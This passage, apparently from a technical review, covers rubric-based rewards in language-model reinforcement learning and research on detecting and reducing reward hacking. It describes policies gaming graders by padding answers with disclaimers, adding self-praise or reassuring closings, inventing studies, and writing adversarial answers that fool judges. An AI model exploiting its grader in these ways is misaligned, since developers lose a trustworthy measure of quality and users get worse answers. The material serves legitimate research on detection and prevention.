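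Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat a rubric like an exam. Item response theory, which test designers use to compare exam questions, gives each criterion a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. Discrimination is how sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality *z* meets criterion *j* with probability

$$P(v_j = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

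where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior assumption that most answers are near average:

$$R = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \log P(v_j \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

For example, suppose three criteria each have a discrimination of 1 but differ in difficulty: mentioning fluids (−1), asking for the baby's age and temperature (0), and advising urgent care (1). If σ is 1, an answer that meets only the fluids criterion gets −0.34, and one that meets only the urgent-care criterion gets −0.25. An equally weighted sum would give both answers the same score.

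This reward still doesn't account for how important each criterion is. If the clothing and aspirin criteria also have a difficulty of −1, answer C gets a higher reward than answer B, because B fails several easy criteria. The method also assumes that every criterion measures the same underlying quality, which is doubtful for a rubric that rewards both brevity and detail.

A small network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and criterion, then updates its predictions as the policy changes. Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B trained with this method met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than with the weighted sum, and 0.8 points more than with POW3R. For hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. But each figure comes from a single training run, and two other models showed no clear gain (−0.2 and +0.1).

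The more convincing benefit is faster training. The same parameters show which criteria would be most informative, so the grader can skip the rest. When the grader judged only half the criteria, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with all criteria judged. Training steps on medicine and science took 24% to 29% less time.

Both Tyagi and colleagues and Yazdani and colleagues measure success mainly by how well answers satisfy rubrics. This measure is close to the coverage score that rose in the ProRubric study while the medical advice got worse. It is encouraging that Yazdani and colleagues' policies wrote shorter answers than policies trained on the weighted sum, but neither paper reports a test of anything like appropriateness.

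### Choosing a rule

A weighted sum suits criteria where meeting one can reasonably make up for missing another, such as optional details in a travel guide. It is also the easiest rule to inspect, so it is a sensible first choice while a developer is still finding mistakes in the criteria. If the rubric contains near-duplicate criteria, the correlation-aware weights from Recursive Rubric Decomposition can reduce double counting.

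For medical triage and other tasks where one omission can ruin an answer, a developer should group the criteria or use one overall score. Grouping is easier to audit, while an overall score doesn't require rewriting the criteria but depends more on the grader's judgement. A gate makes sense for the few requirements that nothing can offset, if the policy already meets them some of the time.

POW3R is worth trying when answers differ on only a few of many sound criteria. Item response theory is worth trying when grading costs dominate and the criteria measure one kind of quality. Neither method changes which omissions an answer can make up for by meeting other criteria, so a developer who needs to prevent such trade-offs still has to add groups or a gate. Some image-generation systems don't compute a total and instead base each image's reward on whether it wins or loses a comparison.

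## Detecting a model that games its rubric

A policy's training reward can rise because its answers are improving or because it is learning to exploit the reward. To tell which, a developer needs judgements of the same answers from models that have no influence on training.

### Three judgements of the same answers

The procedure starts with a few hundred test prompts that the policy never trains on. At regular intervals, the developer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, has it answer these prompts, and collects three judgements:

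1. The training grader applies the rubric, as it does during training.
2. A panel of stronger models from different developers applies the same rubric.
3. Judges that can't see the rubric compare each answer with the untrained model's answer.

The training grader and the panel score the same answers to the same prompts using the same criteria, so if only the training grader's score rises, the policy is probably exploiting that grader's errors. If both scores rise but judges without the rubric prefer the untrained model, the rubric probably leaves something out, just as the fever rubric leaves out the dose of paracetamol.

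In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the training grader's scores with those of a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, every 20 steps. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had both graders score its answers on the hard part of HealthBench. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Claude costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers used it only for these checks.

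The size of the gap between two graders' scores is weak evidence of gaming, because one grader may simply be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises, so Yang and colleagues treat divergence as the warning sign. They acknowledge that the scores could also diverge because the stronger grader's errors change with the policy. For instance, if Claude marked down bullet points, its score would fall as the policy used more of them, even if the advice stayed equally good.

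### A weak training grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all three judgements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. The runs in each subject differed only in the training grader. One used GPT-4o-mini and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run.

The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, it graded answers to 300 test prompts in each subject, counting a criterion as met only if all three models accepted it.

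The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored only a few points lower than the others in an ordinary test of agreement with medical and science experts. The test used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both and the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts grading the same professional tasks reached 81.3, so the panel agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

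### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measure how much of what the policy has just learned to get credit for is undeserved. For each criterion, let *N* be 1 if the training grader accepts it at this checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. Let *J* be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With *w* as the criterion's weight,

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

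Suppose the training grader newly accepts three items of the fever rubric: urgent care (weight 1.0), asking for age and temperature (0.7), and fluids (0.3). All three panel members reject the urgent-care item and accept the others. The exploitation rate is 1.0/2.0, or 50%. If one panel member had accepted the urgent-care item, the rate would be zero. The aspirin item doesn't count if the grader already accepted it at the previous checkpoint.

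| Subject and training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Using a larger policy didn't avoid the problem. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

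The rate can rise even if the policy gains no more undeserved credit than before. Suppose ten equally weighted criteria are newly accepted in one interval and four of them are mistakes, a rate of 40%. If real improvement then slows and the next interval brings only two deserved credits and another four mistakes, the rate rises to 67%. A developer should therefore also look at the panel's score.

Here the panel's score supports the diagnosis. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, it rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then slipped to 36.0% by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising. The policy did improve under the weak grader before progress stopped. The HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, followed the same pattern, rising from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and falling to 27.7% by step 450. The paper says this drop lost a quarter of the gain, but by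 its own figures the loss is about a fifth. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a lower bound, because they count a credit as wrong only if the whole panel rejects it. But the true rates could be lower, because a panel may unanimously reject credits that an expert would allow. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that three frontier models were systematically stricter than experts about whether answers met criteria. If the panel were equally strict throughout, all the rates would be higher, but that wouldn't easily explain why the rates rose only with the weak grader.

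### Three kinds of grading error

The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and both sides' explanations and described how the training grader had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three kinds of error. The examples below apply them to the fever rubric:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer asks for the baby's temperature but not its age |
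| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | The answer says infections are dangerous for newborns, and the grader infers the advice to seek urgent care |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer recommends a routine appointment, and the grader accepts it as urgent care |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, the better grader. Each kind of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both graders, and these shares barely changed during training.

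The most common subtype, at 32.9% of all cases, was giving credit when only one part of a two-part criterion was met. Splitting such criteria before training should make this mistake less likely, though the study didn't test this. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so the classification assumes the panel was right in every dispute.

### When the panel and the rubric-free judges disagree

To look for faults that the rubric leaves out, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the final medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when judging without it.

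The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger training grader reduced the drop in the overall rating but didn't prevent it. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it fell by 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science.

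Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics give too much credit for mentioning things. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require it to avoid something, such as a false statement. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is much harder than listing what a good one should mention.

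The policy improved on the "contains" criteria, which carried more of the weight. The share it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4% and which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

This evidence is correlational, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that answers that met more "contains" criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false hardly changed. Longer answers seem to contain more mistakes mainly because they contain more claims.

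### Whether rubric-free judges are a fair standard

Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges without the rubric to score conciseness and to rate factual correctness by counting errors. One or two false claims earned a 5, and three or four earned a 3. A longer answer with the same error rate therefore scores lower. They also told the judges to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. That preference is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's style.

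On HealthBench prompts, the two standards conflict. The same trained model improved from 21% to 31% by the physicians' criteria. The judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model, but only in 57% of the pairs where both methods had a clear winner.

Judges without a rubric can also contradict each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges compared science answers from an untrained model and from one trained on a weighted sum. Among the pairs each judged consistently, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. The trained model's answers were more complete but more repetitive, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the extra content as worth the length.

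Rubrics can also bring a judge closer to expert opinion. In *ResearchQA* (2025), human experts agreed with each other on 84% of preferences between answers to research questions. The best judge was 12.7 points below that level without a rubric and 9.6 points below it with one. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* found that GPT-5 agreed with the majority of experts on 75.3% of overall preferences, but Claude 4 Sonnet agreed on only 50.0%.

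There is still good reason to take the judges' preference seriously in medicine, where all three of Mahmoud and colleagues' judges preferred the untrained model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a similarly trained model also did worse on physicians' criteria for appropriateness. But a change in judges' preferences doesn't prove that the answers got worse, so it is better to read the answers and check.

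People also need to read some of the answers because a policy can learn to fool judges that never graded it during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B's preferences to train smaller judges, then used those judges to train policies. Policies trained by judges that reason before deciding scored well with GPT-OSS-120B by writing adversarial answers, which also fooled other judges on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

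*Health-SCORE* (2026) recommends checking a model's answers against independent human-written criteria and looking for repetitive or templated answers. Length alone is an unreliable sign of gaming. Training with Health-SCORE's rubrics shortened the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, but the paper warns that the model could still be taking shortcuts.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

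A panel of frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside grader. It measures how far the policy has learned to write as if it had seen the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the rubric and without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

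$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Suppose the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. If the gap starts to widen again, the policy is moving away from the answers it would write if it could see the rubric and followed it.

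In each of the four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of training will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of training, so it was not a useful signal for when to stop.

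The researchers ruled out two other explanations. The panel's scores for the answers written with the rubric stayed high throughout, at 75% to 83% in medicine, so the gap did not narrow because those answers got worse. Length doesn't explain the pattern either, because answers grew most in the runs with GPT-4o-mini, where the gap stopped closing.

Stopping training at the right time gained little in these experiments. Across three sizes of policy trained on medicine with GPT-4o-mini, the checkpoint chosen by the self-internalization gap scored at most 0.13 points below the best panel score. The checkpoint chosen by the training grader's score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best. Each configuration was trained only once.

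More seriously, the measure can't detect what the rubric leaves out. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training, but would need other judgements to decide whether the model had improved.

### Planting known biases in the grader

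In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when the policy started gaming the reward, so it is hard to tell whether a detector is right. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting the bias themselves. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the grader's ordinary score:

$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

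Here *b* is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The testbed records the clean score and the bonus separately, so the researchers can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus without improving its clean score. The clean score still comes from a language model, but on a sample that two of the researchers graded by hand, the model's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

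They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four biases on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking starts, by their definition, when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature both pass set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Six of the eight runs showed hacking:

| Dataset | Feature that earns the bonus | Step when hacking started | Odds ratio |
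|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular closing phrases, such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words, such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Praise for its own answer | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Praise for its own answer | 478 | 0.53 |

The policy didn't find the bonus for reassuring language on VerInstruct or for a fixed structure on HealthBench, probably because it rarely wrote that way on those tasks.

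The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, shows whether the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contain it, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy finds a bias sooner when the feature tends to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then reinforces the feature along with answer quality.

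The six main runs fit this explanation fairly well, but further tests weaken it. The researchers repeated the closing-phrase run and the three-part-structure run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both bonus sizes, the three-part structure had the higher odds ratio, yet hacking started much later. With the 0.3 bonus, it started at step 316 for the three-part structure and step 133 for the closing phrase. With the 1.0 bonus, it started at steps 262 and 70, respectively. The paper nevertheless says that the relationship holds for every bonus size.

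A bias seems to spread faster when the policy can produce the feature more easily. In most runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 points in the 100 steps after hacking started. The three-part structure spread more slowly, and Qwen3-4B wrote it only 66% of the time when directly asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most harm. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. General benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. The model trained on VerInstruct with a bonus for self-praise did badly at following instructions, but scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without a bias.

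### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model agent that reads logs of prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards but has no access to the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut the policy might be using, and writes programs to measure how common that shortcut is. It then narrows down the step at which the shortcut started to spread.

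The researchers compared RHDA with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and with a simple monitor that reads answers and reasoning from 16 checkpoints separately. The errors are the distances from the reference step, added up over the six runs:

| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 | $0.06 |
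| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Simple monitor with Qwen3.5-plus | 217 (three runs) | 3 | $0.003 |

RHDA was off by an average of 20 steps. It beat Claude Code running the same underlying model, so its search procedure seems to help. The simple monitor did badly because a polite closing looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when most answers have one. Showing the monitor the rewards as well didn't help, and it still missed three runs.

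These results probably overstate how well RHDA would work in practice. Each run had one planted bias, and most of the biases left obvious traces in the wording or layout. RHDA also searched the logs after the fact, which is easier than noticing a shortcut when it first appears. All six runs tested contained hacking, and the paper doesn't report tests on the two runs without hacking, so RHDA's false alarm rate is unknown.

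RHDA also sometimes got the timing roughly right but misidentified the shortcut. In the run that rewarded reassuring closings, it was only seven steps late, but it described the shortcut as padding the answer with comments about itself. A developer who relied on that description might write a new criterion that penalizes such comments but not the closings.

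## Changing the criteria during training

A rubric written before training can only cover the answers its writers expected. Repairing it beforehand helps with faults that somebody thought to look for, but the policy keeps changing for hundreds of steps. It starts to meet some criteria every time, so they no longer provide a training signal, and it develops behaviors that no criterion covers. Several methods therefore change the criteria during training.

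### How a fixed rubric wears out

If every answer in a GRPO group meets a criterion, that criterion is saturated and has no effect on the advantages. In a group of eight, if the policy meets a criterion with probability *p* and the answers are independent, all eight meet it with probability *p*⁸. This happens in 0.4% of groups when *p* is 0.5, 43% when *p* is 0.9, and 92% when *p* is 0.99.

*RARE* (2026), a method for open-ended writing, tracked the share of initial criteria that had at least once given full credit to all eight scripts in a group. This share rose faster late in training. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, when all answers in a group received the same reward, it was almost always because they all met every criterion rather than because they all failed the rubric.

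New faults are harder to count. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user asking how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric only requires the answer to mention that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, and the researchers would like the rubric to reward the first addition. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the new criterion would reward a false claim.

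### Comparing the policy with an earlier version of itself

In OnlineRubrics, the current policy and a control model each write eight answers to a prompt. The control is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. About eight criteria are left after it removes duplicates, and the grader applies them alongside the human-written ones. The published algorithm starts a new list at every step, so a mistaken criterion affects only one update unless o3-mini writes it again.

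The theoretical argument assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of them missing from the rubric. The error in the policy's update then has an upper bound:

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_{\text{missing}} \rVert_1$$

The last factor is the total size of the missing weights, so finding missing criteria lowers the bound, but only if those criteria are correct and have the right weights. A wrong criterion adds an error that the formula doesn't include.

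The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 everyday prompts with human-written rubrics, and separately on 1,864 science and mathematics prompts. These are the results for the everyday prompts. The first column of scores uses human-written test rubrics, which contain none of the new criteria, and the others show how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a competitor's:

| Training criteria | Test rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
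|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, untrained control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria drawn from single answers did almost as well as criteria drawn from pairs on the test rubrics, but less well when a judge compared the answers with a competitor's. The largest gain over human-written criteria was 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. It shrinks to 2.4 points after the adjustment for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it.

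### Criteria from what a research agent finds

The writer of a rubric for a research question may not know the facts a good answer should contain. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a report with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 read search results for each question and wrote criteria that were used throughout training.

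At every step, GPT-4.1 also reads the policy's reports and, in the main setup, the searches behind them. It writes positive criteria for strengths or newly found facts that the rubric doesn't cover, and negative criteria for bad behavior, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes the citations look very precise.

To keep the list short, the system removes every added criterion on which all answers score the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number from the top. For a yes-or-no criterion with pass rate *p*, the standard deviation is

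$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The standard deviation of a criterion's scores is 0.5 if four of eight answers pass, 0.33 if seven pass, and zero if all do. The ranking reflects only how much the answers differ, so a criterion about a dangerous dose that one answer in eight gets wrong would rank below a trivial one that splits the group evenly. Once the policy stops copying text, the criterion against copying is also dropped, and GPT-4.1 has to detect the copying again if it returns.

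The finished agent averaged 65.6 on four tests of long research answers, compared with 53.9 before reinforcement learning and 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research. The changing criteria explain only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning. When Shao and colleagues trained with the initial criteria alone, the average on three of the tests was at most two points lower, though the gap widened as training went on.

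A stronger model isn't essential for writing the criteria. After 1,000 steps, the average was 59.6 when the GPT models wrote the criteria and did the grading, and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model the agent started from, did both.

### Rewriting flawed criteria and adding missing ones

When a policy exploits a rubric, either an existing criterion has a loophole or no criterion covers the fault. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrite criteria that have loopholes and can add ones that are missing. They argue that exploits are hard to tell from legitimate differences in OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu, which lack a good answer to use as a standard. They also object that those methods add criteria without limit, but in the published designs OnlineRubrics starts a new list at each step and DR Tulu caps the size of its list.

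In CARE, GPT-4.1 sees the rubric and writes a reference answer for each prompt. During training, a judge compares this reference with the policy's highest-scoring answer. If the policy's answer seems to exploit a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that breaks a prohibition gets a reward of zero. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

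In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric only required the output to be a script. The policy wrote Python code. The judge then added a criterion requiring a broadcast script and prohibiting a programming script.

The sharper criteria can create new loopholes. For a question about music and plant growth, the judge changed a request for detailed examples into a requirement to name at least two studies. A policy without access to search could meet that requirement by inventing studies.

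These are results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base on Arena-Hard 2.0, which compares answers, and InfoBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions:

| Training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the reference answers | 1.3 | 82.2 |
| Fixed checklists | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| OnlineRubrics | 3.2 | 79.0 |
| CARE, only fixing exploits, without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 |
| CARE, only fixing exploits | 5.3 | 82.9 |
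| CARE, only sharpening | 9.3 | 81.1 |
| CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 |

Without the reference answers, revising the rubric led to a lower InfoBench score than using the fixed checklists. An audit suggests that this is because the judge identifies exploits less reliably without a reference answer. Two strong models both agreed with 95.2% of its decisions about exploits when it had one, but with only 65.3% when it didn't. CARE's advantage therefore depends on access to a stronger model, though imitating that model's answers directly worked much less well on Arena-Hard.

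The policy also kept improving for longer with CARE. Its win rate against the reference answers was still rising at step 300, whereas with fixed checklists it peaked around step 100 and then fell. Three repeated runs with CARE all reached 45%. Each step took 41% longer with CARE than with fixed checklists.

### Clarifying a criterion without changing its meaning

A judge that may write any criterion can also change what the rubric requires. *MetaRubric* allows revisions to a criterion's wording but not to its requirement. The revisions are meant to stop graders from giving credit for missing content. In one test, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers to remove everything a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still marked the criterion as met in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

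Vague wording makes this worse. Under the criterion "considers the patient's location", an answer can get credit for mentioning that guidelines differ between regions. The criterion "asks for the patient's location" is harder to satisfy by accident.

The rubric stays fixed within each stage of training. Between stages, a model reads the policy's answers and proposes a clearer wording for a criterion. The system accepts the change only if it makes verdicts on held-out answers agree better with a reference panel and a separate review finds that the original requirement is intact. By the end of training, the system had revised 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria, and the average criterion had grown from 40.8 words to 46.3. Because the system can only reword existing criteria, it can clarify the item on the baby's age but can't add one on the dose of paracetamol.

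On the accuracy part of HealthBench's hard questions, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 after MetaRubric. MetaRubric also adds evidence checks and a separate question-answering reward. Keeping these but freezing the criteria's wording and weights lowered the score by 3.2 points, to slightly below ordinary GRPO, so the gain seems to depend on revising and reweighting the criteria. However, Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, scored 13.3 without any of MetaRubric's changes.

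The researchers then trained a new model on the final rubric, which they kept fixed, and it scored only 9.0. They conclude that the sequence of revisions matters because each revision matches the policy's errors at the time. But training on the final rubric gave a lower score than training on the original, so the revisions may have suited the answers one policy gave late in training without making the criteria better in general. Each result comes from one run, which is not enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

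### Hiding part of the rubric

A developer can make the reward harder to exploit without writing new criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues hide a random part of the rubric at every training step but always keep at least three criteria. A policy that has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary gets credit for it only when the criterion on organisation is in use. All answers in a group share the same hidden criteria, since otherwise two identical answers could get different rewards.

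Let *u* be an answer's advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and δ the difference between its verdict on a criterion and the group's average verdict. If each criterion has a probability *f* of being hidden,

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u) = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

On average, hiding criteria only shrinks the advantage. It adds the most noise when an answer outscores the others because of a single heavily weighted criterion, so the policy should learn such shortcuts more slowly than broad improvements.

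Dividing by the standard deviation can change the average too. In a group made up only of fever answers like B, which advises urgent care, and C, which covers the smaller items instead, C always scores higher with the full rubric. But of the ten ways to hide two of the five criteria, B scores higher in four, C scores higher in four, and they tie in two, so the average push towards C disappears. This is a lucky result of these particular weights, and hiding criteria at random is no substitute for setting the weights properly.

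Hiding criteria helps mainly late in training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the outside grader, hiding about half of them raised Qwen3-8B's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. In medicine, the best scores at any point were much closer, at 31.2 and 31.5. In science, hiding criteria reduced the decline from the peak score but didn't prevent it. The score fell by 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were hidden.

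Hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and hiding 60% did slightly worse than hiding none. Duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which improved the scores further.

### Adding one criterion at a time

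*Rubric Curriculum RL* starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest always has half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria each earlier one has 12.5%. The researchers chose 100 steps because, in training on one criterion alone, scores on that criterion kept rising but the overall quality of the stories peaked around step 100.

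The grader is a frozen copy of the untrained model. For each criterion, it compares every pair of answers in the group, and an answer's reward is the share of the others that it beats. An answer that beats three of the seven others gets 3/7. This reward can't saturate in the usual way, because the grader has to pick a winner even when every answer is good, but its choice is noise if the answers are equally good.

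Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the untrained model 70.5% of the time. This doesn't show that the method beats a fixed rubric, which the annotators didn't compare it with. The automatic tests do make that comparison. FictionBench gives the win rate against the untrained model with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and the other columns give the reported improvement on HealthBench and on its subset of criteria that several physicians had validated:

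| Training | FictionBench (%) | HealthBench | Validated subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed general rubric, absolute scores | 57.5 | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Fixed general rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Separate rubric for each conversation | not applicable | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| Added criteria, absolute scores | 55.7 | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Added criteria, pairwise comparisons | 73.9 | +14.6% | +25.4% |

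Pairwise comparison matters most for stories, while adding criteria gradually matters most for health advice. The paper attributes this to health criteria being easier to check, so that absolute scores already work well for them. But the 13 general health criteria came from HealthBench's own rubrics, which probably helped the model on that test.

The order of the criteria doesn't seem critical on FictionBench, where three random orders gave win rates of 73.9% to 81.0%. The number of comparisons is a bigger practical problem. A group of eight answers has 28 pairs, so 13 criteria need 364 comparisons per prompt. With 16 answers, they would need 1,560. People also have to write the criteria in advance, so the method doesn't protect against faults they didn't foresee.

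### Measuring progress when the reward keeps changing

Changing the criteria makes the training reward a poor record of progress. An answer that misses only the clothing item in the fever rubric scores 0.91. If the developer adds a criterion on the safe dose with a weight of 0.9, and the answer doesn't give a safe dose, its score falls to 2.9/4.1, or 0.71. In CARE's main run, the training reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the policy returning to prompts whose criteria had become stricter. Pairwise rewards are even less informative, because their average in each group is always 0.5.

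A rising reward doesn't reliably show that the policy is improving, because revisions to the criteria can drift towards rewarding whatever it already does. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward weren't always the best on outside tests.

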